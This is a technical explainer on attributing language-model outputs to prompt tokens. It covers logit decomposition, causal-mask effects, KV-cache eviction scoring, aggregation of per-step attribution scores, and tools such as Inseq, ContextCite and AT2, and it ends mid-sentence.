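Suppose the vocabulary had only "black" and "the", with logits of 3 and 1 after "The dog is". The probability of "black" would then be 0.88. If "is" contributed 2 to the logit of "black" and nothing to that of "the", subtracting that contribution would leave both logits at 1 and the probability of "black" at 0.50. The score of "is" would be log₂ 0.88 − log₂ 0.50, or about 0.8 bits.

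The method requires only one forward pass, and the shares add up exactly to the logits. But subtracting a token's share differs from removing the token, because the attention weights, scaling factors and slopes all come from a run in which the token was present. If "French" causes a head to attend to "dog", part of the influence of "French" remains in the share of "dog".

Oh and Schuler applied the decomposition to the 125-million-parameter OPT model on English news, conversations and other texts. For each of 162,882 words, they took the context word with the highest score and tested which factors explained the size of that score. One was collocation, the tendency of words such as "wedding" and "groom" to occur together. They measured it with pointwise mutual information, which compares how often two words occur together with how often they would by chance. The table shows how much adding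 each factor improved the statistical model.

| Factor, in the order added | Gain in log-likelihood |
|---|---|
| Collocation of adjacent words | 6,151 |
| Collocation within documents | 3,195 |
| Syntactic dependency | 1,982 |
| Coreference | 26 |

The order in which factors are added affects these gains, because each factor gets credit only for what earlier factors left unexplained. For example, adjectives often form collocations with their nouns, so collocation takes some of the credit that syntax might otherwise receive. Oh and Schuler added the strongest remaining factor at each stage, so collocation still came first in a fair comparison.

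The farther away the top-scoring word was, the larger its score tended to be. This is consistent with the results on context length because the analysis included only the top word for each prediction. Distant words seldom matter, but when they do, they can have a large effect. Cífka and Liutkus also found that large changes at long distances were rare and often came from important pieces of information.

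Oh and Schuler also checked whether the highest-scoring words were syntactically related to the predicted word. They were in 56 percent of cases, compared with 29 percent for randomly chosen words from the same sentence. The rate was highest for adjectives with their nouns (83 percent) and for compounds (80 percent), which are also strong collocations. It was 70 percent for verbs with their direct objects despite weak collocation, so syntax probably had some effect of its own.

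When a singular proper noun referred to something mentioned earlier, the top-scoring word belonged to an earlier mention 61 percent of the time. For personal pronouns, the figure was only 27 percent, lower than the 37 percent that would come from always choosing the most recent word of the same part of speech. The difference between proper nouns and pronouns seems to come from copying, since 69 percent of the singular proper nouns repeated the main word of an earlier mention. Larger models may well handle pronouns differently. The results from 2025 support the importance of nearby text in models about sixty times as large, but they don't cover whether collocation still outweighs syntax.

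### What earlier tokens can't take into account

Because of the causal mask, the cache entries for a passage are the same whatever question follows it.

Suppose a prompt contains the list "hammer, apple, chair" and asks which item is a fruit. If the question comes first, the network can check each item as it reads the list and store the result in that item's vectors. If the question comes last, the network has to store the items first and compare them with the question afterwards. Sen Sharma, Rogers and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Process Lists With General Filter Heads*, found evidence of both strategies. A small number of attention heads encode the criterion, such as being a fruit, in their query vectors and apply it to the stored items. In some situations, however, the model evaluates each item early and stores the result as a flag.

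The order of the parts of a prompt can have a large effect on accuracy. In *Lost in the Prompt Order*, Ok and Lee (2026) gave 21 models of 0.5 to 9 billion parameters multiple-choice questions about a passage. The models averaged 69.3 percent accuracy when the passage came before the question and options, and 54.5 percent when it came after them, about the same as with no passage.

Familiarity with the format doesn't seem to explain the gap. The gap was nearly identical in models with and without instruction tuning, and five examples in the unfavourable order raised accuracy by only 3.1 points. The models could also still repeat the options accurately. Ok and Lee conclude that the causal mask is responsible, because it prevents the model from using the passage when it processes options that come before it. They tested this by changing which information reached the options.

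| Prompt order and change | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| Passage, question, options | 69.3% |
| Same order, options can't attend to the passage | 42.5% |
| Question, options, passage | 54.5% |
| Same order, with option vectors copied from a passage-first run | 60.5% |
| Same order, options repeated at the end | 62.8% |

Copying the vectors closed about two fifths of the gap, and repeating the options closed more than half. Both results support the explanation. The drop to 42.5 percent is harder to interpret. It took accuracy well below its level in the unfavourable order, so blocking the attention probably also disrupted the network in other ways. Models without a causal mask, such as BERT, showed almost no gap, but they are older and smaller, and may have done poorly in both orders.

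Only the worse order lets the model use the question while processing the passage. For this task, being able to use the passage while processing the options apparently mattered more.

Ok and Lee also computed gradient times input. The passage received 80 percent of the total score in the better order and 34 percent in the worse one. The score was right to fall, but 34 percent is still high, because the passage had almost no effect on accuracy in the worse order.

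### Lifting the mask inside the prompt

In the segment-based masking of Katz and colleagues, position i in the prompt may attend to position j if

j ≤ i  or  S(i) = S(j)

where S(i) is the block that contains position i. The system prompt and the user's message form separate blocks, so software can still reuse the stored system prompt for different users. Output tokens keep the ordinary causal mask. In the translation example, the vector at "dog" could now contain information from "black".

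Each position in a block can attend to the token it would have to predict, so predicting the prompt no longer serves a purpose. The network processes the prompt only to prepare the output, and average accuracy still rose in all seven models. The causal mask therefore seems to keep useful information out of the stored prompt.

All seven models improved on six of the eight tests, but four did worse on HellaSwag, which has longer prompts. Katz and colleagues suspect that the length limit in their fine-tuning caused this. All the tests were multiple-choice, so the results may not carry over to long documents or free-form answers.

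The models also had to learn to use the new mask. When Katz and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3.2 in the ordinary way and lifted the causal mask only for testing, average accuracy fell to 0 percent in the 1-billion-parameter model and 5.5 percent in the 3-billion-parameter model. Lifting the mask in a standard model therefore doesn't measure how much the causal restriction limits its performance.

### Which attention during reading affects the output

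Even under the causal mask, much of the attention inside the prompt may have little effect on the answer. He, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Accelerating Prefilling via Decoding-time Contribution Sparsity*, tested this by multiplying every attention weight by a factor θ, set to 1. The factors leave the computation unchanged, but the gradient

∂f / ∂θₗᵢⱼ

shows how sensitive the output is to the attention from position i to position j in layer l. For f, they used the logit of the correct first output token in a task where the model had to look up a value in a long list.

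The gradients were then averaged over three regions: attention to the first few tokens and to close neighbours, attention from the end of the prompt to distant tokens, and attention from the middle of the prompt to distant tokens. The models were Qwen2.5-7B and two 8-billion-parameter versions of Llama 3.

Attention to neighbours and to the first tokens had high gradients, as did distant attention from the end of the prompt. Distant attention from the middle had much lower gradients, even though its weights were slightly higher than those from the end. In the last 16 of the Llama models' 32 layers, the gradients for distant attention from the middle were close to zero. He et al. call this decoding-time contribution sparsity, meaning that some attention in the prompt has substantial weight but contributes almost nothing to the output.

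An average close to zero doesn't prove that every connection is unimportant, because positive and negative gradients can cancel and a few important connections can be averaged out in a large region. Removing the attention is a stronger test. He and colleagues took the first 2,048 tokens of 1,024 Wikipedia articles and stopped positions 512 to 1,024 from attending to distant tokens. The table shows perplexity for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct.

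| Distant attention from positions 512–1,024 | Tokens 1,024–1,152 | Tokens 1,920–2,048 |
|---|---|---|
| Kept in all layers | 8.31 | 7.81 |
| Removed in the half of layers with the lowest gradients | 8.58 | 7.82 |
| Removed in all layers | 8.76 | 7.90 |

In the selected half of the layers, this attention clearly helped predict the text immediately after it but made almost no difference about 900 tokens later. If the prompt had ended shortly before token 1,920, the attention would have mattered for predicting the prompt but hardly at all for predicting the output.

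The result also held for complete tasks. He and colleagues removed distant attention from the middle of the prompt in 16 of Llama-3.1's 32 layers and tested the model on RULER, a benchmark with prompts of 4,000 to 128,000 tokens. The average score fell from 90.4 to 90.2, but it fell to 72.7 when they removed this attention in all layers. The lower layers therefore do most of the useful combining of distant parts of the prompt. The share of layers that can do without this attention depends on the model. For Qwen2.5-7B, He and colleagues removed it in only 8 of 28 layers.

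### How many layers the output needs to read from

In these experiments, later steps could still attend to the whole prompt in every layer. SPEED, a method described in *Shallow Prefill, Deep Decoding* (Oh, Jeon and colleagues, 2026), removes that access in the upper layers. It processes prompt tokens only through the first K layers, so the upper layers have no keys or values for them. Output tokens still pass through all layers, but in the upper ones they can attend only to each other and, in the main version, to the BOS token.

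Oh and colleagues trained the 32-layer Llama-3.1-8B base model to follow instructions with different values of K and measured its average score on 11 benchmarks.

| Layers that store the prompt (K) | With BOS kept in all layers | Without BOS in upper layers |
|---|---|---|
| 32 (standard) | 51.4 | – |
| 28 | 51.3 | 50.2 |
| 24 | 51.2 | 49.1 |
| 20 | 49.9 | 48.6 |
| 16 | 45.4 | 44.3 |

With BOS available, the model lost almost nothing when the top eight layers had no access to the rest of the prompt. BOS always comes first, so under the causal mask it can't contain a summary of the prompt. Its benefit probably comes from its role as an attention sink.

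These models learned to work without the upper-layer entries, so the table doesn't show that a standard model ignores them. Oh and colleagues also applied the restriction to a model trained in the ordinary way and tested it on HotpotQA, which requires combining facts from several documents. The model answered 55.4 percent of questions exactly right without the restriction and 55.3 percent at K = 28. At K = 24, it answered 37.5 percent exactly right. That run apparently didn't keep BOS in the upper layers, which may account for some of the drop. The result still suggests that a standard model uses prompt entries above layer 24, although it can learn to do without them.

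This is consistent with the finding by He and colleagues that distant attention inside the prompt is dispensable in the upper half of the network. They only stopped most prompt positions from gathering information from distant tokens in those layers, and the output could still use those positions' keys and values. A prompt token can thus finish collecting useful information by the middle of the network while later steps still read its vectors in the upper layers.

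Measurements of attention also point to the middle layers. In the standard instruction-tuned model, Oh and colleagues found that attention from output tokens was most concentrated on particular parts of the user's message at layers 13 to 15 for mathematics, reasoning, knowledge and instruction-following. In reasoning and knowledge tasks, total attention to the message was highest in layer 1, but it was spread more widely there. In *FastKV*, Jo, Song and colleagues (2025) gave Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct a 128,000-token input and recorded the 512 tokens that received the most attention in each layer. This set of tokens changed quickly from layer to layer up to about layer 15 and then became much more stable.

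Upper layers remain essential for the tokens that the model writes. When Oh and colleagues also stopped output tokens from attending to each other above layer 24, the average score fell from 51.2 to 47.2. *POP* (2026) measured each layer's importance separately for the two phases and found that the final layers' importance was close to zero for processing the prompt but extremely high for generating the output. One likely reason is that the final layers mainly turn the vector at a position into a prediction of the next token, and that prediction is unused at almost all prompt positions. *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?* (2025) offers some support, since its interventions showed that layers in the second half of the network don't build further on intermediate results from earlier layers.

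*TokenGate* (2026) learns which prompt tokens to keep above a certain layer, whereas a fixed cutoff treats them all alike. The upper layers store keys and values only for the selected tokens, but the output can still draw on the whole prompt through the lower layers.

The necessary depth also depends on the task, so a model's architecture alone does not determine it. For coding, attention to the user's message was most selective in layer 3, and the score with K = 16 was 71.0, compared with 74.6 for the standard model. Low cutoffs hurt performance more on mathematics and instruction-following. A cutoff that works for one kind of prompt may therefore remove information that another needs.

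## What changes when the first output token is written

At the end of the prompt, the model has processed the whole request but hasn't written anything yet. If it already attends most to the prompt tokens that later steps will use, scores from the reading phase are a fair guide to which tokens matter during generation. Otherwise, the tokens need to be scored separately for generation.

The best measurements come from engineers who shrink the key-value cache. With a long prompt, the cache can take up more memory than the model's weights. In Phi-3-mini, for example, the weights take up roughly 7 gigabytes, while the cache for 128,000 tokens takes up about 48 (Zhang, Gurses and colleagues, 2026, *DropKV*). Software can save memory by deleting the entries of most prompt tokens before generation, which engineers call cache eviction. Later steps can't recover a deleted entry, so the software has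 to predict which entries they will need.

### Guessing from the end of the prompt

Li, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *SnapKV*, base this prediction on the last positions of the prompt, typically 16 or 32 of them. In each attention head, these positions vote for earlier tokens with their attention weights. The score of token j is

score(j) = Σᵢ aᵢⱼ

where i runs over the last positions. The software smooths the scores across neighbouring tokens, keeps the highest-scoring entries together with those of the last positions, and deletes the rest. The smoothing keeps passages together. Without it, the model might retrieve the country code of a phone number and invent the other digits.

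Li and colleagues tested the idea on conversations with prompts of more than 3,000 tokens and answers of more than 512. They divided the end of each prompt into 20 windows of 128 tokens. For each window, they compared the prompt tokens that received the most attention from that window with those that received the most during generation. The tokens the last window attended to most closely matched those used during generation, across four successive 128-token stretches of the answer.

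Which tokens were important also depended on the task. When Li and colleagues paired the same document with different instructions, the model attended most to different parts of it. So the end of the prompt carries information about the coming answer, but an average over 128 positions is too coarse to show a change at a single token.

### The shift at the first output token

Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *DeferKV*, measured the boundary one position at a time. They tested Qwen3-8B, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.3 on three summarisation tasks and one code-completion task, with 30 examples for each combination of model and task, or 360 cases in total.

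Each model wrote its full answer with the complete cache. Wang and colleagues then examined attention from the last 32 prompt positions and the first 8 output positions. To compare them fairly, they counted only attention to the prompt before its last 32 tokens and rescaled it to sum to one. Their reference was the average of these rescaled distributions from the ninth output position onward.

They compared each position with the reference in two ways. Write p for the attention distribution of the position, o for the reference and m for the average of the two. The first measure is

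similarity = 1 − [½ KL(p‖m) + ½ KL(o‖m)]

The part in brackets is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, a symmetric variant of KL divergence. With base-2 logarithms, similarity ranges from 0 to 1, where 1 means the distributions are identical. The second measure, recall, is the share of the 512 tokens with the most attention under the reference that are also among the position's own top 512.

If a position's attention weights over three tokens are 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and the reference weights are 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, the cosine similarity is about 0.98. Recall for the top two tokens is 1, because the same two tokens have the highest weights in both distributions.

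The table shows the gains, averaged over all layers, heads and cases.

| Move | Similarity | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| From the last prompt position to the first output position | +0.056 | +0.052 |
| From one output position to the next, on average | +0.009 | +0.007 |

A gain of 0.052 in recall corresponds to about 27 more of the 512 tokens. The next seven output tokens together add about 0.063 in similarity and 0.049 in recall, which is about as much improvement as the first output token brings alone.

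The prompt positions already agreed moderately with the reference, and agreement generally increased towards the end of the prompt, though not at every position. The measurements therefore support a modest shift when the model writes its first output token. Much of what later steps attend to can be identified before the model writes anything, but the positions at the end of the prompt predict it imperfectly.

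This shift occurs between the step that predicts the first output token and the step that predicts the second. The model predicts the first token, "Le", at the last prompt position, so the second step is the first to take a word of the answer as input.

Both measures are averages, so they can understate a token that matters at only a few steps. "Black" may matter greatly for "noir" and very little for any other word. In a long summary, a name that the model needs only once would get little attention on average across all later steps. Tang, Jiao and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting Future Utility*, therefore define a token's later importance in a head as the largest value, over all later steps, of its attention weight times the size of its projected value vector. Scores from the end of the prompt predicted this importance much less well in some heads of Mistral-7B than in others, a difference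 hidden by an average over all heads.

### Evidence from a sliding window

Wang, Ji and colleagues (2025) had found a similar jump with a different method in *Lookahead Q-Cache*. They moved a window of eight positions from the prompt into the answer while a model summarised government reports. For each placement, they compared the 1,024 prompt tokens that the window attended to most with the 1,024 that the whole answer attended to most. The two sets overlapped more when the window was near the end of the prompt than when it was earlier, and the overlap rose suddenly once the window included one or two output tokens.

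The reference covered the whole answer, so windows that included output tokens partly overlapped with it, which favours them slightly. The DeferKV measurements avoid the overlap by starting the reference at the ninth output position, and they still show a jump.

Recall also jumped when the window contained tokens from a worse answer, which the model had written with most of its cache deleted. It was lower than with tokens from the proper answer, but still clearly higher than with prompt tokens. Even a poor start to an answer seems to direct attention towards the relevant parts of the prompt.

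### What the shift means for the answers

Waiting for the first output token before deleting anything from the cache can help only if the end of the prompt is an imperfect guide to which tokens matter for the answer. Wang, Li and colleagues tested whether waiting helps on LongBench, a collection of 16 long-text tasks. The table gives average scores for Qwen3-8B, which reached 49.8 with its full cache.

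| Prompt tokens kept per layer | SnapKV | DeferKV |
|---|---|---|
| 64 | 37.8 | 44.0 |
| 128 | 43.0 | 46.1 |
| 256 | 46.2 | 47.5 |
| 512 | 47.9 | 48.4 |
| 1,024 | 48.8 | 49.0 |

Waiting helps most when the cache is very small, because every wrong choice then displaces something useful. But the columns don't isolate the output token's effect, because DeferKV also gives more weight to later positions. Without the output token, DeferKV scored 44.4 with a 128-token cache. The output token therefore accounts for slightly more than half of DeferKV's advantage over SnapKV at that size.

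Waiting longer added little. On summaries of 32,000-token reports, the score was 27.06 after one output token and 27.21 after four.

The benefit was much larger on RULER, which tests whether a model can find and combine specific items in a long text. With a cache of 1,024 tokens per layer, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct averaged 66.4 with SnapKV and 81.4 with DeferKV, compared with 93.5 for the full cache. Even when attention shifts only modestly on average, the shift can evidently involve the tokens that the answer depends on.

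### Is it only attention?

A high attention weight doesn't establish that a token influences the output. Zhang and colleagues derive exactly how the output of a head changes when software deletes one token. Write pⱼ for the attention weight of token j, vⱼ for its value vector and a for the head's output, which is the weighted sum of all value vectors. After the deletion, the remaining tokens take over the weight of token j in proportion to their own, and the output changes by

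Δⱼ = pⱼ / (1 − pⱼ) · (a − vⱼ)

A token matters if it has substantial weight and its value differs from the head's output. For example, if three tokens have weights of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, and their values are, for simplicity, the single numbers 0, 10 and 3, the output is 0.6 · 0 + 0.3 · 10 + 0.1 · 3 = 3.3.

| Token | Weight | Value | Weight times value | Change in output if deleted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
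| BOS | 0.6 | 0 | 0 | +4.95 |
| black | 0.3 | 10 | 3.0 | −2.87 |
| is | 0.1 | 3 | 0.3 | +0.03 |

Even within a single head, a token's contribution to the sum is different from the effect of removing it. BOS adds nothing to the sum, but deleting it changes the output most because the other two tokens take over its weight. An older proposal, *Attention Score is not All You Need for Token Importance Indicator* (2024), multiplies each token's attention by the size of its value vector. This gives attention sinks such as BOS a very low score, and the paper warns that software might then delete them by accident.

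Bilal, Mohsin and colleagues (2026), in *Monte Carlo Estimation for KV Cache Eviction*, tested whether the shift at the boundary also matters when the score is the effect of removal. Their method has four steps:

1. After reading the prompt, the model writes several short trial continuations, by default four of eight tokens each.
2. For the query at each trial position and at the end of the prompt, the software computes how much deleting each prompt token would change the output of each head.
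3. It keeps the tokens with the largest effects.
4. It discards the trial continuations, and the model writes the real answer.

With room for 128 tokens in the cache, Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.2 scored 35.9 on LongBench when the software used only the end of the prompt to choose which tokens to keep. One trial continuation raised the score to 39.8, and several raised it to 40.3, compared with 42.5 for the full cache. The trial continuations changed about 20 percent of the tokens kept. The effect-of-removal formula brought only a minor improvement, so which positions the software used mattered more than whether it measured attention or the effect of removal.

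One of their measurements does not fit this pattern. They compared the query vectors at the end of the prompt with those in the later answer by matching each later query to its nearest neighbour in direction. The similarity score was 0.785 for the end of the prompt and 0.786 with one trial continuation, even though that one continuation had produced most of the improvement in the answers. With eight continuations, the score reached 0.811. Bilal and colleagues point out that this score measures only the directions of the queries, not the effect of deleting a token. Small changes in direction could still change which tokens rank highest, since softmax magnifies differences between their attention scores.

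Even the exact formula covers only one head in one layer, so it misses indirect paths, in which a prompt token acts through the vectors of later prompt tokens.

*Global Importance Estimation for KV Cache Eviction* (Kim and Park, 2026) accounts for indirect paths between tokens by passing importance along the attention weights, much as PageRank passes importance along links between web pages. In one layer of Llama-3.1-8B, on a collection of essays, these scores predicted later attention better than direct attention did, and keeping the tokens they selected changed the model's predictions less. The test used various points in continuous text, so it doesn't measure what changes between prompt and answer, but it shows that direct attention misses some of the tokens that later predictions need.

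### Is it only the chat template?

In a chat model, the last tokens of the prompt usually come from the chat template. When Qwen3's reasoning mode is off, its prompt ends with a marker that closes the user's turn, a header for the assistant's turn, a pair of empty reasoning tags and a line break, as the template in *Lend Me Your Eyes* (2026) shows. The first output token is usually an ordinary word, so the jump could reflect a difference between formatting tokens and words.

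If formatting tokens were the main cause, the ordinary words just before them should agree better with later attention than the formatting tokens do. In the DeferKV measurements, agreement generally rises towards the end of the prompt, which is roughly the opposite. But the rise is uneven, and the averages combine three models with different templates. If agreement dips at the last token, part of the 0.056 increase is a recovery from that dip. Comparing the first output token with the last word of the user's message, separately for each model, would help settle this.

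A standard model does the same computation when it reads and when it writes, so the jump must come from the text at that point rather than from the act of writing. The cause must be which token it is and the fact that it follows the assistant's header.

### Internal vectors before and after the boundary

The vectors inside the network also differ between prompt and output. In *The Truth Lies Somewhere in the Middle (of the Generated Tokens)*, Qwen3-14B received 1,024 image captions, each with an instruction to imagine the scene, and wrote 128 tokens per caption. The researchers then compared the model's vectors for the captions with an image model's vectors for the pictures. The comparison gives a high score when captions of similar-looking pictures have similar vectors.

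The average vector over the output tokens scored 0.410, higher than the vector at any single output position. The average over the prompt tokens scored 0.184, no better than the best single positions near the end of the prompt. The causal mask probably explains the difference. Early prompt positions can't attend to later tokens, so including them weakens the average, while every output position can attend to the whole caption.

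The gap between the two scores probably overstates the difference between prompt and output vectors, because both scores use the final layer, while prompt vectors scored best in the middle layers and output vectors in the late ones. The result for prompt vectors agrees with the finding that the final layers matter little for processing the prompt. The scores measure how well the vectors capture the scene, not how much any prompt token influenced the output.

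In one experiment, the researchers turned off the model's reasoning mode and inserted "Let me recall what I know" at the start of its answer. The phrase contains nothing about the picture, but the match with the image vectors rose sharply at that point. So text in the answer can change the model's internal state even when the model didn't generate it.

Another result seems to tie the effect to the model's own writing. As Qwen3 writes, its vectors pass through recognisable phases, such as repeating the prompt and recalling facts. These phases disappeared when another model, OLMo3-7B-Think, processed the same text. But OLMo3 is a different network and also didn't write the text, so either could explain the difference. OLMo3's vectors also matched the images better on Qwen3's text than on its own, so a model's own output doesn't always produce the most informative vectors.

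## Adding up scores over the steps of an output

An attribution table has a separate row for every output token, but users often want to know which parts of the prompt mattered for a sentence or a whole answer. To find out, they have to combine the scores in each prompt token's column into a single number. There are several ways to do this, and which token comes out as most important can depend on the method.

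### Six rules for one table

Suppose the model has already written "Le", and a user wants to explain why it continues with "chien est noir". The table gives made-up occlusion scores for two prompt tokens, measured as changes in log-probability.

| Step | French | black |
|---|---|---|
| chien | 2.0 | 0.0 |
| est | 0.9 | −0.6 |
| noir | 0.1 | 3.4 |

"French" matters most for "chien", when the model has written only one word of French. "Black" has a negative score for "est" because it makes "noir" a plausible next word after "Le chien", and this takes probability away from "est".

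Six common rules give these totals:

| Rule | French | black | Ranked first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sum | 3.0 | 2.8 | French |
| Mean over steps | 1.0 | 0.93 | French |
| Maximum | 2.0 | 3.4 | black |
| Sum of absolute values | 3.0 | 4.0 | black |
| Normalise each row, then sum | 1.63 | 0.57 | French |
| Weight the steps, then sum | 2.1 | 3.4 | black |

We normalise a row by dividing it by the sum of its absolute scores. In the last rule, "chien" and "noir" have weight 1 and "est" has weight 0.

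The sum of a token's scores shows how much less probable the whole phrase would be without that token. Removing "French" lowers the log-probability by 3.0, which makes the phrase about 20 times less probable. Removing "black" makes it about 16 times less probable. The negative score for "est" correctly lowers the total for "black".

The mean ranks the tokens in the same order as the sum, because it divides every total by the same number of steps. It gives the average effect per output token, so you can compare outputs of different lengths.

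The maximum shows whether a token was decisive at any single step. This is useful for tracing one name or number, but it leaves out the token's effect at every other step.

Adding up the absolute values of a token's scores measures how much the token changed the predictions in either direction. A token that makes some words in a phrase more likely and others less likely can score high even if removing it would leave the probability of the phrase unchanged.

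Normalising the rows gives every step the same weight, so a token's total reflects its average share of the credit per step. "French" has the highest total here largely because "black" has no effect on "chien", so "French" gets all the credit for that row. It would get the same credit for that row if its score were 0.002 instead of 2.0.

Weighting the steps before adding up a token's scores shows how much the token contributed to the steps that the user considers important, so the total depends on who sets the weights and why.

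The choice of span can matter as much as the choice of rule. In the earlier example, "French" had a score of 4.5 for "Le". If the span includes that step, "French" ranks first under the first five rules.

### When step scores add up to a span score

The plain sum has a useful property that the other rules lack, apart from the mean, which differs only by a constant factor. Write F for the log-probability of the whole output and fₜ for the log-probability of step t. As the chain rule shows,

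F(x) = log p(y | x) = Σₜ log p(yₜ | x, y<ₜ) = Σₜ fₜ(x)

Let Aᵢ(f) be the score that a method gives prompt token i for a quantity f. The method is linear in f if, for any quantities f and g and any constant c,

Aᵢ(f + g) = Aᵢ(f) + Aᵢ(g)  and  Aᵢ(c·f) = c·Aᵢ(f)

Applying this to F gives

Aᵢ(F) = Σₜ Aᵢ(fₜ)

So the score of a token for the whole output equals the sum of its column. For occlusion, this is easy to check:

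F(x) − F(x without i) = Σₜ [fₜ(x) − fₜ(x without i)]

The identity also holds for gradient times input, because the derivative of a sum is the sum of the derivatives. It holds for Integrated Gradients because the integral of a sum is likewise the sum of the integrals. It holds for Shapley values, which SHAP estimates, because they are weighted averages of differences like the one above.

All steps must use the same output text, baseline and eligible tokens. Keeping the text the same means rescoring the original output after each removal. If the model wrote a new answer each time, the steps would predict different words and their scores could not be added up.

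The condition on eligible tokens matters because Integrated Gradients can give a prompt token a different score when output tokens are eligible too, as the example with f = 3·a·o + 2·b showed. Computing the full table and then deleting the output columns can therefore give different prompt scores from holding the output fixed from the start. With occlusion, both procedures give the same prompt scores.

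Taking absolute values breaks the identity because positive and negative effects no longer cancel. The absolute scores for "black" add up to 0.6 + 3.4 = 4.0, but the phrase's log-probability falls by only 2.8 when "black" is missing. Normalising also breaks the identity because it divides each row by its own total. Doubling fₜ would double the scores in a row but leave the normalised scores unchanged.

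The identity also fails if the method explains probabilities instead of log-probabilities, since the probability of an output is a product of its steps.

A gradient method can explain F directly, which is faster than explaining every step and adding up the results. Admoni, Amir and colleagues (2025) do this in *Aligning What LLMs Do and Say*, where they call F the sequence log-probability. They use Integrated Gradients with 25 points along the path, so one output takes 25 gradient computations. Explaining each step of a 400-token output separately would take 10,000.

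They wanted to know whether a model's explanation of its answer draws on the same prompt tokens as the answer itself. For each multiple-choice question, they scored the prompt tokens once for the answer and once for each of five explanations, then compared the rankings. A sum and a mean give the same ranking, because they differ only by a constant factor.

But the attribution method made a large difference. For Llama-3.1-8B on a set of commonsense questions, the average rank correlation between answer and explanation was 0.42 with Integrated Gradients but only 0.18 with LIME, which removes random sets of prompt tokens and fits a linear model to the results. Both methods explained the sequence log-probability, so scores can differ between methods even when they explain the same quantity.

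### Long outputs and steps that only produce grammar

A sum grows with the length of the output. A prompt token that scores 0.02 at each of 300 steps has a total of 6.0, more than "black" gets for determining the colour. That can be correct, since an instruction to write formally may change every word a little, and the sum includes the combined effect.

But small scores can also be noise. If each of the 300 scores is a random error of +0.02 or −0.02, the errors mostly cancel, and their sum is typically around 0.35 in magnitude. The sum of their absolute values is always 6.0. Adding absolute scores over a long output can therefore make an irrelevant token look important.

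Dividing by the number of steps makes long and short outputs comparable. Monteiro Paes, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Level Explanations for Generative Language Models*, explain the mean log-probability of the output tokens:

S(x) = (1/T) Σₜ log p(yₜ | x, y<ₜ)

The mean, by contrast, can understate a prompt token that matters at only one step. If a token scores 3.4 at one step of a 100-token answer and 0 at every other step, its mean is 0.034. A user who ignores tokens below a fixed threshold might discard the source of the answer's only fact.

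Many steps also produce tokens that are mainly grammatical, such as an article or a comma. The preceding words often make these tokens nearly certain, so removing a prompt token changes their log-probabilities only slightly, and they add little to a plain sum. But normalising the rows gives a comma as much weight as a name, so tiny differences between prompt tokens at the comma can affect the final ranking.

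Weights can reduce the influence of such steps, but they are hard to choose automatically. The attribution library Inseq can multiply each step's scores by a property of that step, such as the probability of the predicted token. This would often give more weight to steps that predict grammatical words, because models tend to be most certain about those. Weighting by entropy, a measure of uncertainty, gives more weight to steps where the model was uncertain, but a model can also be uncertain when the choice doesn't matter, such as between two synonyms.

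Admoni and colleagues give no scores to punctuation and formatting tokens in the prompt. This removes columns from the table, but the commas in the output still have rows and contribute to the total. To study a single fact, it is usually simpler to score only the words that state it.

### What Inseq and Captum do by default

Inseq keeps the output steps separate unless the user asks it to merge them. Its defaults for a single step depend on the method:

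- For gradient methods, each token initially has one score per number in its embedding. Inseq takes the length of this vector (the L2 norm), which removes the signs, and then normalises the scores at each step.
- For occlusion, it leaves the scores unchanged.
- For attention, it averages over layers and heads.

When the user merges several output tokens into a span, Inseq keeps the score with the largest absolute value, along with its sign. Scores of 0.3, −0.7 and 0.1 become −0.7. In the translation example, this puts "black" ahead of "French", by 3.4 to 2.0. If Inseq normalises the rows first, as it does by default for gradient methods, "French" is ahead, by 1.00 to 0.97.

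The code in Inseq's *aggregation functions* (2023) multiplies the probabilities of the merged steps, which correctly gives the probability of the span. But it takes the merged attribution score from only one of those steps, so the score doesn't explain the span's probability. Users who want a score that does can select a plain sum and turn off normalisation. With Integrated Gradients, they also need to check whether earlier output tokens were eligible.

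Captum, a general attribution library for PyTorch models, scores the output as a whole. According to Monteiro Paes and colleagues, its version of LIME explains the log-probability of the output, which is the sum of the log-probabilities of the tokens chosen at each step.

Chang, Cao and colleagues (2024), in *XPrompt*, describe Captum's one-token-at-a-time method with probabilities instead:

scoreᵢ = p(y | x) − p(y | x without i)

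We can score a token by how much removing it lowers the output's probability or log-probability. Both scores rank the tokens in the same order, because the removal that lowers the probability most also lowers the log-probability most. But only the log-probability score is a sum of scores for each step of the output.

### ContextCite: scoring a span by removing random sentences

Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues (2024), in *ContextCite*, need fewer runs than occlusion because they remove many pieces of the prompt at once. Their method scores the sentences of a supplied document for a whole response or any part of it:

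1. Remove a random set of sentences from the document. Each sentence has a one-in-two chance of staying.
2. Rescore the original response with the shortened document and record its probability p.
3. Convert p to log(p / (1 − p)), the logit of the probability, which has no upper or lower limit and is therefore easier to fit with a linear model.
4. Repeat this for several random sets.
5. Fit a linear model that predicts the logit from which sentences were present. The weight of each sentence is its score.

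To explain only part of a response, the method uses the probability of that part, given the document, the question and the response so far. This is what the Attribution Contract calls a span-level score, and like other such scores, it leaves out indirect influence.

In one example, Llama-3-8B answered a question about the weather in Antarctica from a document of 98 sentences, and the method used only 32 random sets. Ordinary least squares can't determine 98 weights from 32 measurements, so Cohen-Wang and colleagues use LASSO, a form of regression that pushes most weights to zero. This works because usually only a few sentences matter. In the example, two sentences accounted for most of the effect, and the effect of removing both was about the sum of the effects of removing each one alone.

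The scores don't follow the summation identity exactly, because LASSO isn't linear in the quantity it fits and the logit of a product isn't the sum of the logits. The discrepancy from using logits is small for most long responses, because the logit and the log-probability are almost equal when the probability p is small (−4.595 and −4.605 at p = 0.01). They differ greatly for a short answer that the model is almost certain of. At p = 0.99, the logit is 4.595 and the log-probability is −0.010.

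A sentence scores high when it makes the response more probable, whether or not it supports the response. For example, if the model misreads a sentence and draws a false conclusion from it, that sentence should score high. Cohen-Wang and colleagues call this kind of scoring contributive attribution. Corroborative attribution looks for sentences that support the response, and in this example it might find none.

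### AT2: learning which attention heads to trust

ContextCite needs a new set of runs for every response. Its successor, AT2, learns from such experiments once and then predicts their results from attention weights. For each attention head h in layer l, it computes how much attention the steps of the output pay to a piece of text s:

Attnₗₕ(s) = (1/T) Σₜ Σᵢ∈ₛ aₜᵢ

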